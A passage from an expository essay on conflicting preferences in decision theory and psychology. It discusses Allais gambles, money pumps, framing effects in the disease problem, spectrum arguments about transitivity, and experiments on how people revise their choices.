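Buchak keeps the outcomes simple and changes how people combine them. They start with the value of the worst outcome, and then add each possible improvement multiplied by a weight. The weight depends on the probability of doing at least that well. For a cautious person it is smaller than the probability itself, and might be its square. If nothing is worth 0, $1m is worth 1 and $5m is worth 2, the calculation goes like this:

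| Gamble | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1m for certain | 1 | 1 |
| B: 10% chance of $5m, 89% of $1m, 1% of nothing | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| C: 11% chance of $1m, 89% of nothing | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| D: 10% chance of $5m, 90% of nothing | 0.10² × 2 | 0.0200 |

This person prefers A to B and D to C without regret. On Buchak's account, these choices really violate independence but can still be rational.

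Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson would rather treat the person's concern as part of what that person has preferences about. *Counterfactual Desirability* (2017) argues that the value of what happens often depends on what could have happened, and extends Richard Jeffrey's decision theory to allow for this. Having nothing when you would otherwise have been a millionaire is then worse than having nothing when you would probably have had nothing anyway. A person can mind this without feeling regret, just as a patient who doesn't get a kidney may mind whether she ever had a chance of one. Someone who makes the Allais choices for this reason can still be choosing the option with the highest expected value for them.

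An experiment could help to distinguish these accounts. Suppose someone has chosen D over C and can now decide whether the same ticket or separate tickets will settle what each gamble would pay. Their decision doesn't change D's prizes or their probabilities, so Buchak's cautious person should be indifferent. But it does change the chance that they will win nothing but would have won with C, which is 1 per cent with a shared ticket and 9.9 per cent with separate tickets. Someone who minds missing out in this way should choose the shared ticket.

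### Can a dealer still pump Maurice?

If a dealer could still drain Maurice of money after he had redescribed his options, there would be some reason to think that the redescription hadn't solved his problem. Suppose again that an ordinary week at home is worth 10 points to him, Rome 7, mountaineering 4, and home after refusing mountaineering only 2. Filipović describes a series of trades like this one:

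1. Maurice has a mountaineering trip and pays a small fee to exchange it for Rome.
2. He pays another fee to exchange Rome for a week at home.
3. The dealer offers him mountaineering. Maurice would now look like a coward if he stayed at home, so he pays a third fee to go.

Maurice ends up with the trip he started with and has lost three fees, even though his redescribed preferences are transitive. Broome thinks this is unfair to Maurice and compares the dealer to someone who steals Maurice's shirt and sells it back to him, because the third offer itself makes the week at home worse. Filipović replies that the dealer didn't know anything that Maurice didn't. If transitive preferences don't protect people from such trades, the money pump isn't a good argument for having them.

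Foresight partly protects Maurice. If he knows about the third offer, he can see that paying for a week at home will only lead to mountaineering, so he stops at Rome, having paid one fee for something he prefers.

The dealer could instead reorder the offers, as Gustafsson suggested for the lecturer. Maurice now starts with a week at home, and the dealer first offers to let him keep it for good for a fee. If he declines, he may exchange it for Rome, and if he declines that too, he may exchange it for mountaineering. He knows that he would accept mountaineering at the end rather than look like a coward, and that he would take Rome to avoid reaching that offer, so he pays the fee. Under the simple description, he has paid for something he could have kept for free by declining every offer. Under the finer description, the free week at home would have come after refusing mountaineering and been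 worth 2 points, while the week he bought is worth 10. He seems to have made a good deal, unless paying to avoid the mountaineering offer is also cowardly.

So whether the dealer has exploited Maurice depends on how we tell outcomes apart. *Money-Pump Arguments* counts two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them, which is close to Broome's principle. Gustafsson needs this principle for people whose preferences still form a cycle after redescription. For example, someone might share Maurice's other preferences but prefer mountaineering even to a week at home when the only alternative was Rome. A dealer can't exploit this cycle directly, because nobody can offer a choice between those two outcomes.

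Gustafsson answers that it's plausibly rational to care about cowardice, but not about the alternative as such. A week at home when the only alternative was Rome therefore counts as the same outcome as a week at home without being a coward. That outcome can also be offered as an alternative to mountaineering, for instance when a friend needs someone to look after a sick dog, because staying at home then isn't cowardly. A dealer could use such cases to build a money pump.

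This pump doesn't work on the original Maurice, because he would stay at home with the dog. But the argument relies on a claim about what it is rational to care about, which a Humean can't accept. *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments* (Filipović, 2023) argues that anyone who adopts Mamou's reply must therefore either accept Broome's conclusions or lose money pumps as an effective argument for the axioms.

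### Predicting other choices

We can test a redescription without deciding what people may rationally care about, by checking whether the added feature predicts choices other than the ones it was introduced to explain.

If Maurice goes mountaineering because he doesn't want to look like a coward, he should stay at home when he has a good excuse, such as a sick dog. He should also accept some other frightening invitations that he would privately like to refuse. If he leaves the dog with someone else and goes mountaineering anyway, fear of looking like a coward probably wasn't his reason. He might say he thought nobody would believe the excuse, but then he should stay at home if his friends have met the dog and would believe him.

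Offering all three holidays at once would distinguish Maurice from Mauricette. If Maurice stayed at home, he would look like a coward for refusing mountaineering, so he should choose Rome. Mauricette would be homesick in Rome because she could have stayed at home, so she should choose mountaineering.

The tagging method yields no prediction here, because "home, when Rome and mountaineering were both available" is a new outcome. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* makes a related point about another of Gustafsson's arguments, which needs an extra assumption to get from preferences between pairs to preferences among all three options. An explanation such as cowardice or homesickness can connect the two.

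Further choices can test how much the added feature matters. As before, looking like a coward must subtract more than 6 points from an option's value to Maurice. Suppose he turns down a climbing course worth 1 point to him, although this makes him look just as cowardly. The penalty must then be less than 9 points. If he also turns down a sailing trip worth 5 points, and looks just as cowardly for it, the penalty must be less than 5. No single penalty fits all three choices, so he needs a different explanation.

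Herb's hatred of Fiat-instead-of-Volkswagen predicts nothing beyond the choice it explains. Filipović considers another version of Herb, who thinks Italian car shares will do worse than German ones because of the countries' history in the Second World War. This is a terrible reason, but it predicts that he'll prefer BMW to Ferrari. If he does, his redescription passes the test, since a bad reason can still explain what someone chooses.

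A Humean can therefore accept the test, because it limits what others should believe about Maurice's preferences without limiting what he may care about. This doesn't completely answer Broome, because someone who sincerely cared about every pairing for its own sake would still have transitive preferences, whatever they chose. But their choices between pairs wouldn't be enough evidence that they cared in this way, since anyone's choices would fit that description equally well.

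## Did the words mean the same thing each time?

Two statements conflict only if their words mean the same thing in both. Redescription resolves conflicts like Maurice's by adding a feature to an option. But sometimes no extra feature is needed, because the listener misunderstood what the person said. The claim that the person meant something else is factual, and evidence can count for or against it.

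### Why charity is only a default

Donald Davidson imagined a friend who sees a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls both have two masts, so the friend may have mistaken one for the other. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more likely that he uses the word "yawl" for boats that other people call ketches.

To work out what a friend means by calling a boat a "yawl", a listener needs some idea of what he believes about the boat, but to work out what he believes, the listener needs to know what his words mean. Davidson's solution was to assume that speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent, and to choose the interpretation that best fits this assumption. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Applied to preferences, it implies that interpreters who find a conflict should first doubt their interpretation. This is sensible because people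 misunderstand each other much more often than they flatly contradict themselves.

But if interpreters blamed every conflict on a misunderstanding, nobody could be found to have inconsistent preferences, and the emptiness problem would return. Davidson only required people to be mostly right and consistent, so a particular belief can still be wrong, or a particular preference inconsistent with the rest.

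Sometimes the more believable interpretation is that the person made a mistake. In a 1973 example by the philosopher Richard Grandy, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him isn't a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. The only man with a real martini is a philosopher out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Paul obviously means the man in front of him and is wrong about him, even though taking him to mean the man in the garden would make his statement true. Grandy concluded that we should attribute the beliefs and desires that make sense in the person's situation, even if some of the beliefs are false. So an interpreter who removes a conflict should be able to explain how the person came to understand the options that way.

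### The disease problem

Psychologists have tested this kind of reinterpretation most thoroughly on the disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment about the 600 people at risk. Participants read one of two versions and had to assume that the scientific estimates were exact:

| Version | Sure programme | Gamble | Chose the sure programme | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | one-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving no one | 72% | 28% |
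| "Die" (155 people) | 400 people will die | one-third chance that no one will die, two-thirds chance that all 600 will | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, so both versions seem to offer the same two programmes. Each participant answered only one version, so the experiment didn't show anyone contradicting themselves. But 72% and 78% add up to 150%, which is 50 points more than 100%. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants would therefore have chosen the sure programme in one version and the gamble in the other, had they been given both.

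Tversky and Kahneman explained this by how people treat gains and losses. The word "saved" makes the outcomes sound like gains, and people tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble. "Die" makes them sound like losses, and people tend to gamble to avoid a sure loss. On this explanation, the preferences really conflict, because people rank the same two programmes differently depending on the wording.

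### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

A number can mean a minimum or a maximum rather than an exact amount. "You need £20 to get in" means at least £20, and "this lift holds eight people" means at most eight. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people read the sure programmes as "at least 200 people will be saved" and "at least 400 people will die".

On this reading, the sure programme saves 200 people or more in the first version, and 200 or fewer in the second. The gamble saves 200 on average in both. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible should choose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second, as most people did. Those people's preferences would be coherent, and the disease problem wouldn't show a framing effect, because the two versions would describe different programmes.

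Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, describes three experiments that Mandel ran to test this:

1. The same people answered both versions, with unrelated tasks in between. When the sure programmes said "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", the wording made no significant difference. When they said "at least", it made a large one.
2. Each person saw only one version, with "exactly", with "at least", or with the number alone. The number alone produced a medium-sized effect, "at least" a large one, and "exactly" no significant effect.
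3. Some people read a complete description of the sure programme, which said that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not. The effect disappeared for them. After choosing, everyone said whether they had taken the number to mean "at most", "exactly" or "at least". Only those who answered "at least" showed a framing effect.

In the last result, people said how they had read the numbers only after they had chosen, so their answers may not show what they understood at the time. Someone who had picked the sure programme to save 200 people could justify it by saying they had read "200" as "at least 200", and someone who had gambled could justify that by saying they had read "400 will die" as "at least 400 will die". These justifications would produce the same pattern even if nobody had read the numbers that way at first.

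The second experiment was also small, with about 38 people in each group, according to *Exactly* by Simmons and Nelson (2013), who read Mandel's paper before its print date. With the number alone, 58 per cent chose to save 200 people for certain, and 26 per cent chose to let 400 die for certain, a gap of 32 points. With "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 per cent, a gap of 16 points. With groups this small, the margin of error on that 16-point gap is about 22 points either way, so the true gap could have been zero or the full 32.

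Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in his classes for years. In the two most recent years, with 250 students, 63 per cent chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25 per cent chose it when it was described as letting 400 die.

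Mandel replied that their results didn't differ significantly from his. He was also puzzled that their participants hardly distinguished between "exactly" and "at least", which might mean that they weren't reading closely. The reply is reasonable, but if the two sets of results are compatible, his experiment is only weak evidence that "exactly" removes the effect.

### Do people still differ when they understand the numbers?

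People may not notice a single added word. In 2016 Chick, Reyna and Corbin used instructions, detailed examples and several quizzes to teach people that if a programme saves 200 of 600 people, the other 400 die. People who understood this still showed a robust framing effect.

They also found that the framing effect disappeared when they left out the gamble's chance of saving no one, and grew when they stated only that chance. This is hard to explain by the "at least" reading, because these people had learned to fill in whatever a description left out. Valerie Reyna argues instead that people reduce the numbers to a simple gist. "Some people will be saved" sounds better than "some will be saved or none will", and "some people will die" sounds worse than "some will die or none will". A defender of Mandel could answer that someone may pass a quiz and still read the next problem in the usual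 way.

*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports the largest recent test. 1,697 American adults each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Some read the standard wording, while others read complete descriptions, in which both options stated how many would be saved and how many would not, or how many would die and how many would not. Complete descriptions leave no room for an "at least" reading, because if at least 200 of 600 people are saved and at least 400 are not, then exactly 200 are saved.

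| Experiment | Wording | Sure option, "saved" | Sure option, "die" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel | number alone | 58% | 26% | 32 |
| Mandel | "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 |
| Simonsohn's classes | "exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| DeKay | standard | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| DeKay | complete descriptions | 75% | 65% | 10 |

The complete descriptions removed more than half of the gap, but the remaining 10 points are statistically significant. They imply that at least one person in ten would make the conflicting pair of choices even when shown all the numbers. Most earlier studies had found no effect with complete descriptions. DeKay suggests this may have been chance, since those studies typically had fewer than 100 people reading complete descriptions, while his comparison has 477.

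His experiment also shows how much the missing words matter. With the original numbers put in, four of the descriptions he tested were:

| Version | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | 200 saved | two-thirds chance that none are saved | 11% |
| "Saved" | 400 not saved | one-third chance that all are saved | 62% |
| "Die" | 200 do not die | two-thirds chance that all die | 21% |
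| "Die" | 400 die | one-third chance that none die | 82% |

In both versions, some descriptions left out the good half of the sure option and the bad half of the gamble, while others left out the bad half of the sure option and the good half of the gamble. This difference changed the share of people who gambled by more than 50 percentage points. Whether the description was worded in terms of saving or dying mattered much less.

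Mandel's explanation predicts this pattern, because "at least 400 not saved" is worse than exactly 400 not saved. But people would also choose this way if they understood the numbers perfectly and were drawn to whichever option was described more pleasantly. The simplest versions of the two explanations predict the same choices in all 18 conditions DeKay tested.

One of his results favours the second explanation. The wording of the gamble influenced choices nearly twice as much as the wording of the sure option. Yet Mandel had found that "at least" readings are less common for gambles, so if these readings were responsible, the wording of the gamble should probably have mattered less.

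Only one of the models DeKay compared could explain the gap that remained with complete descriptions. In that model, "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved". He hadn't registered the model in advance, but it also fit data from an earlier experiment well. If the model is right, some people know that the options are the same and still respond to how they sound, so the conflict in their preferences isn't due to a misunderstanding.

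### Is a misreading an excuse?

Fisher argues that an "at least" reading can't make people's choices fully rational unless the words really have that meaning. Linguists disagree about whether they do. Some think "200" literally means at least 200, and that listeners narrow it to exactly 200 when the context calls for it. Others think number words have several senses, or that their meaning stays open until the context settles it.

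In the disease problem, readers could reasonably take the fate of the other 400 people to be uncertain, because the figures are estimates and the description of the sure programme leaves those people out, whereas the description of the gamble covers everyone. But the instructions call the estimates exact, and a speaker who knew that a programme would save more than 200 people would normally say so.

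Context can also change what the numbers mean to people. Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996) explained the figures by telling people that the cure contains a rare substance extracted from human organs, with only enough available for 200 patients, and the framing effect disappeared. Mandel later found that people who read this story tended to take "200 will be saved" as "at most 200" and "400 will die" as "at least 400", so the sure programme looked equally unattractive in both versions.

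If we only want to know whether people's preferences conflict, it matters less whether they read the question correctly. Someone who reads "200" as "at least 200" is mistaken about the programmes, but they consistently prefer saving more people to saving fewer. So they need a clearer explanation of the numbers and have no reason to change their values.

### What a choice of words tells the listener

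Two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still give a listener different information, because speakers have reasons for choosing one over the other. In 2003 the psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson reported that people are more likely to call a glass half full if it was empty before, and more likely to describe a treatment by its death rate if it kills more patients than other treatments do. Shlomi Sher and McKenzie added in 2006 that speakers tend to choose positive wording for things they like. A patient told that 20 per cent of people die after an operation, rather than that 80 per cent survive, can therefore reasonably suspect that the operation is dangerous.

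The effect on speakers can be modest. In *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, 40 per cent of participants chose "half full" when comparing the glass with a low level, and 21 per cent did when comparing it with a high one. Most people said "half empty" either way, so a listener could learn only a little from the phrase.

A later experiment by Sher and McKenzie's group tested whether such inferences can produce framing effects. Some participants read about the shots a basketball player had made, and others read about the shots he had missed. Those who read about the shots he made guessed that other players scored less often. The researchers then gave these guesses to new participants as facts about the average player, along with a neutral description of the same man. The new participants rated him more highly when the guess came from someone who had read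 about the shots he made. The beliefs about other players that the original wording produced were therefore enough to change the ratings.

If people make such inferences, they are comparing two different operations, one probably riskier than usual and one probably not, rather than ranking the same operation in two ways. But researchers often assign the wording at random in experiments, so the inference is reasonable but false. Researchers could test this explanation by telling participants that a coin toss had decided the wording. If the effect persisted, it would need another explanation.

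The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further in *Rational framing effects* (2022). He argues that a person can rationally value the same outcome differently under two descriptions, even if they know it is the same outcome. His best-known example is Agamemnon, whose fleet can't sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act, but each description draws his attention to a real and important reason.

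We can't remove this conflict by saying that Agamemnon misunderstood the words, but we may doubt that he really has both preferences. A complete description of the sacrifice would include both that it pleases the goddess and that it kills his daughter. Until he weighs these facts against each other, he has strong reasons both to order the sacrifice and to refuse, but he hasn't ranked either option above the other. Bermúdez doubts that there is always a neutral description under which people can do this weighing. If he is right, Agamemnon's difficulty is worse than an ordinary hard choice, but he must still either give the order or refuse.

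### A chain of pains

An experimenter can replace "200" with "exactly 200", but it is harder to say exactly what someone means by "better". In the 1990s Temkin and another philosopher, Stuart Rachels, put forward what are now called spectrum arguments, which suggest that "better" may not be transitive. One such argument uses 26 ordeals, labelled A to Z. Each lasts a hundred times as long as the one before and is slightly less painful, and we can imagine someone who lives long enough to suffer any of them. If we rate the pain out of 100, the ordeals look like this:

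| Ordeal | Pain at each moment | Duration | Pain multiplied by years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (agony) | 1 year | 100 |
| B | 96 | 100 years | 9,600 |
| C | 92 | 10,000 years | 920,000 |
| … | … | … | … |
| Z | 1 (a mild headache) | 10⁵⁰ years | 10⁵⁰ |

The argument has three steps:

1. A slight reduction in pain doesn't make up for suffering a hundred times as long. So A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on down to Z.
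2. If "better" is transitive, it follows that A is better than Z.
3. But a mild headache, however long it lasts, seems better than a year of agony. So Z is better than A.

Rachels concludes that "better" is not transitive. Temkin argues more cautiously in *Rethinking the Good* (2012) that we must give up at least one belief most of us hold firmly, and that transitivity is a serious candidate.

Temkin explains how transitivity could fail by contrasting two views of what makes an outcome good. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on the outcome itself, so each ordeal has a fixed degree of badness and a cycle is impossible. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter can depend on what we compare the outcome with. Neighbouring ordeals are nearly equally painful, so duration determines which is worse, but A and Z differ so much in pain that duration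 hardly matters. In a symposium on the book in *Law, Ethics and Philosophy* (2014), Oscar Horta defended the Internal Aspects View against Temkin.

### Two meanings or one mistake?

Someone who wants to keep transitivity can say that the word "better" has changed its meaning along the way. Perhaps "A is better than B" means that A contains less total pain, and "Z is better than A" means that Z is less terrible at its worst. Each standard gives a transitive ranking. A is the best ordeal and Z the worst if we rank them by total pain, and the reverse is true if we rank them by their worst moment. The cycle appears only because we have equivocated by combining parts of the two rankings.

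Whether this is true of a particular person depends on what they meant, and we can ask them. If they judged A and Z by the worst moment, they should readily agree that B is better than A in that sense, since B is milder, and that they meant something else by "better" when they ranked A above B. But many people would probably insist that they meant "better overall" every time and considered both pain and duration in each comparison. The equivocation diagnosis is then false of them. Even where it is true, we don't know which ordeal they think is better overall, and they would need to know this to choose.

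If the person meant the same thing throughout and "better" is transitive, at least one of the 26 judgements is mistaken. John Broome distrusts our intuitions about very large numbers, which casts doubt on the comparison between Z and A. Z lasts nearly 10⁴⁰ times the age of the universe, and someone who says they would prefer it is probably imagining a headache that lasts a few years.

Alternatively, one of the small steps is wrong. Some ordeal would then be worse than a slightly milder one lasting a hundred times as long. This is hard to believe of any particular pair, but we know of similar puzzles. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet if we keep going there is no heap left. Temkin rejects the comparison. Removing a grain seems to make no difference, he says, whereas going from one ordeal to the next clearly makes things worse.

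### Is "better" transitive by definition?

Broome thinks we can know that "better" is transitive without examining any ordeals. "Better" is the comparative of "good", as "taller" is the comparative of "tall". Being taller means having more height, so if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, we know without measuring them that Ann is taller than Carl. Broome holds that all comparatives are transitive because of what they mean. Being better means having more goodness, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

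"Further west" is transitive if we measure how far west each place is from a fixed line. It seems like a counterexample because a traveller who keeps going west from London will pass New York and Tokyo and return to London. But if we mean only the direction of travel from one city to the next, we aren't saying that one city has more of some property than another, so "further west" isn't a true comparative in that sense.

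If Broome is right, a spectrum argument can't show that "better" is intransitive. Someone who measured Ann as taller than Ben, Ben as taller than Carl and Carl as taller than Ann would check the tape measure. Likewise, we should look for a mistake or a change of meaning in the judgements about pain. But we can't tell from Broome's argument which of these we will find, or where in the chain it will be.

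Temkin doubts that goodness is like height. Ann's height depends only on Ann, but on the Essentially Comparative View an outcome may have no fixed amount of goodness for "better" to compare. He also thinks that a fact about the word would settle little. Even if we reserved "better" for a transitive relation, perhaps by deliberately replacing our current concept, someone who had to suffer one of two ordeals would still need to know which they had more reason to prefer, and the considerations that led to the cycle would all apply to that question.

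Broome could point out that "more reason" is also a comparative, and repeat his argument. But someone offered the ordeals two at a time could choose by saying "I'll take this one," which contains no comparative. They could still choose A over B, B over C, and so on down the chain, and then Z over A.

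## What do people do when shown that their preferences conflict?

At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Maurice Allais presented his gambles to Leonard Savage, who made the same conflicting choices as most people. Those choices violated Savage's own theory of rational choice, which includes a version of independence. After reflection, he changed one of his preferences and kept the theory. Psychologists and economists have since tested whether other people do the same.

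### Savage's lottery tickets

Savage rewrote the gambles as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

At first he had preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. With the table in front of him, he reasoned like this:

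1. If he draws one of tickets 12–100, it makes no difference which gamble in the pair he chose.
2. So only tickets 1–11 matter, and on those tickets Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 2.
3. Both choices therefore depend on whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000.
4. He would not, so he prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

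According to *The Noble Savage* (The Big Questions, 2010), Savage wrote that preferences can't be wrong in one important sense, because they are subjective, but that in a subtler sense he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the new total, $2,228.41, seems hardly any different. The man then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio.

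Savage's table gives each gamble the same prizes and probabilities as before. It makes the conflict easier to see but doesn't remove it, so he still had to change a preference. If he had appealed to regret, he would have replaced the "nothing" in Gamble 2 with a worse outcome and could have kept both preferences. Similarly, the car buyer could have said that a radio bought with the car is a different purchase from one bought later.

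Independence didn't determine which preference Savage should change. He could also have satisfied it by keeping his preference for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 and switching to Gamble 2 in the first pair. He decided by asking himself what he would do with $500,000 in hand, though he admitted that his original choices still attracted him.

### Arguments for both sides

Savage had a theory to defend, so other people might not react as he did. In a 1974 experiment, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem and then an argument against their choice. Those who had violated independence read an argument for Savage's position, and those who had satisfied it read one for Allais's. Few people changed their choices when they answered again, and the most common response still violated independence.

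The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical. Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment in 2024 with 147 people and real money. At first, 60 people violated independence. After reading the argument for it, 32 of them changed their choices to satisfy it. But of the 87 people who had satisfied independence at first, 33 violated it after reading the argument against it, so the total number of violations rose from 60 to 61.

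The violations did become more uniform. At first they were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and the reverse pattern, which hardly anyone defends. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern. Of the 32 people whom Savage's argument persuaded, half had started with the reverse pattern and may have been choosing carelessly at first.

In all, 65 of the 147 people switched from satisfying independence to violating it, or the reverse, after reading a short argument. Since so many people switched, and in both directions, we can't assume that the choice someone makes after an explanation is the one they really wanted before it, though either argument might have helped people notice what they already cared about.

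### Choosing the rule first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which conditions they wanted to satisfy before showing them any gambles. The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

1. They saw six conditions, including transitivity and independence, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries. For each condition, they decided whether to let the experimenters apply it for them or to make the relevant choice themselves.
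2. They made 33 choices among lotteries with prizes of up to $30.
3. Wherever their choices violated a condition they had selected, they saw the choices and the condition together. They could change the choices, drop the condition, do both, or leave everything as it was.

On average, about 85 per cent of participants selected each condition. To check that they weren't agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each condition, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, take C over A". Only about 10 per cent selected these. Yet people who selected a condition were no less likely to violate it than people who didn't. Of those who wanted to satisfy independence, 75 per cent violated it at least once, and 43 per cent of those who wanted to satisfy transitivity did the same.

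This is how they dealt with the conflicts:

| Condition | Number of conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the condition | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Reversed conditions | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people changed their choices but still violated the condition, or changed both. The percentages are of conflicts rather than people, so someone who violated a condition four times counts four times.

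Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation of a condition a mistake if the person wouldn't stand by the violation after understanding the condition and what their choices imply. By this standard, many violations of transitivity were mistakes. But when people violated independence, they most often left the conflict as it was.

Some people probably left conflicts alone because they were tired. They left 31 per cent alone at the first opportunity to revise and 40 per cent at the last, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, in which people paid $1 to make their own choice instead of using a condition, the share left alone rose from 33 to 65 per cent.

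Others may have been reinterpreting their options. Participants had no way to say that two lotteries differed in a way the condition ignored. Someone who thinks winning nothing is worse after refusing a safer prize would see no conflict, and might sensibly leave both the condition and their choices unchanged. We can't tell from the results how many people thought this way.

### Were the violations mistakes?

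Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence online with 500 people. When their choices conflicted with it, participants changed the choices 31 per cent of the time, dropped the rule 24 per cent and left the conflict unresolved 40 per cent. The figures for the reversed version of independence were almost identical, at 31, 22 and 41 per cent. If people are about as willing to change their choices to fit an absurd rule, these changes aren't much evidence that they think independence is right.

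Participants with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. One participant said that the choices that violated the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they had switched them all to what the rule would pick. This person seems to have used the rule to settle questions on which they had no firm preference. If so, the revised choices were new decisions rather than what the participant had wanted from the start.

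Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one condition at a time. They found that people were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit the real condition than the reversed one for only two conditions: transitivity, and the condition that whoever picks an option from a menu of three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for this menu condition, though the effect was smaller. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of more complicated conditions, even when someone points them out. For several conditions, the laboratory data also show little because few people selected the reversed versions.

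Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd reversed conditions had made the real ones look more attractive. They left the reversed conditions out and let everyone revise, including people who hadn't selected a condition or hadn't violated it. They also chose gambles that give people a reason to violate the conditions, such as this pair:

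| Gamble | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20 per cent chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42 per cent chance of paying €9 and the second only 38 per cent. The first is therefore better if only the prizes and their probabilities matter. But someone who takes it may win nothing and see that the other gamble would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment by Loomes and colleagues, with prizes of £10 and £3, 42 per cent of 90 people chose the second gamble.

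Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as intentional if the person kept the choices and ended up not endorsing the condition, and as a mistake if the person changed the choices and ended up endorsing it. About 70 per cent of the violations they could classify were intentional. They could classify almost half of the participants, and 52 per cent of these intentionally violated at least one condition. The gambles were meant to invite regret, so we can't infer from these percentages how often people intentionally violate the conditions in general. Herweg and colleagues also tested only a narrower form of independence. Still, many people who understand a condition well enough to reject it do reject it, and those who have regret in mind could equally say that they never violated it.

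### Two kinds of politician

People in these experiments knew they were revising something, but people can also change what a judgement is about without noticing. In 1940 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to rank a list of professions that included politics. He told some that other students had ranked politics first, and others that it had been ranked last. Those told it had been ranked first ranked it much higher themselves.

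When Asch asked the students what they had been thinking of, those who had ranked politics highly described national statesmen, while those who had ranked it low described corrupt local politicians. Asch concluded that the object they were judging had changed, rather than their judgement of it, which suggests that they had not simply given in to the majority. A student could move "politics" from one end of the list to the other without changing their opinion of either kind of politician.

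Nobody proposed this reinterpretation to the students. Their only conflict was between their own ranking and their peers', and they resolved it by understanding the word differently. However, Asch asked them about it only afterwards, so some may have thought of the statesmen or the party bosses only when explaining a ranking they had already given.

### Ratings that follow the choice

People can also change their view of an option's features to suit their choice. Lee and Holyoak (2021), in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, had 57 people rate 100 snacks on how much they would like each as a daily snack, how nutritious it was and how pleasurable it was. The participants then chose one snack from each of 50 pairs and rated all the snacks again. Their overall, nutrition and pleasure ratings all moved in favour of the snacks they had chosen.

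People unsurprisingly decide they like a snack more after choosing it, but choosing it doesn't make it more nutritious. Someone who takes the granola bar because it tastes better may come to think it's healthier too, and may sincerely give health as a reason for taking it.

Chen and Risen pointed out in 2010 that part of this effect could be a statistical illusion. Suppose two snacks are each worth 50 points to someone, who happens to rate the first at 47 and the second at 53. If they choose the first snack and then rate both at 50, their ratings will seem to have moved towards their choice, though they like the snacks as much as they did before. When Chen and Risen had people rate everything twice before choosing, the ratings still seemed to shift towards the later choice. But several later studies found a larger shift when people chose after the first rating and before the second, so choosing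 does seem to have some effect.

The ratings shifted more when the two snacks had started out close in overall value, and when one was clearly more nutritious and the other clearly more pleasurable. In these hard choices, people have good reasons on both sides and are probably most likely to end up with conflicting preferences.

Earlier researchers found similar shifts when people chose restaurants and apartments, and when they judged legal disputes. In several of those studies, the shifts began before people had committed to a decision. Lee and Holyoak also found smaller shifts when people did something other than choose, such as comparing how similar two snacks were. So people's views of the options can change while they are still thinking about them, not only when they are defending a choice they have already made.

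### Reasons for choices nobody made

The Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall have shown that people will explain choices they never made. In an experiment they published with colleagues in 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph.

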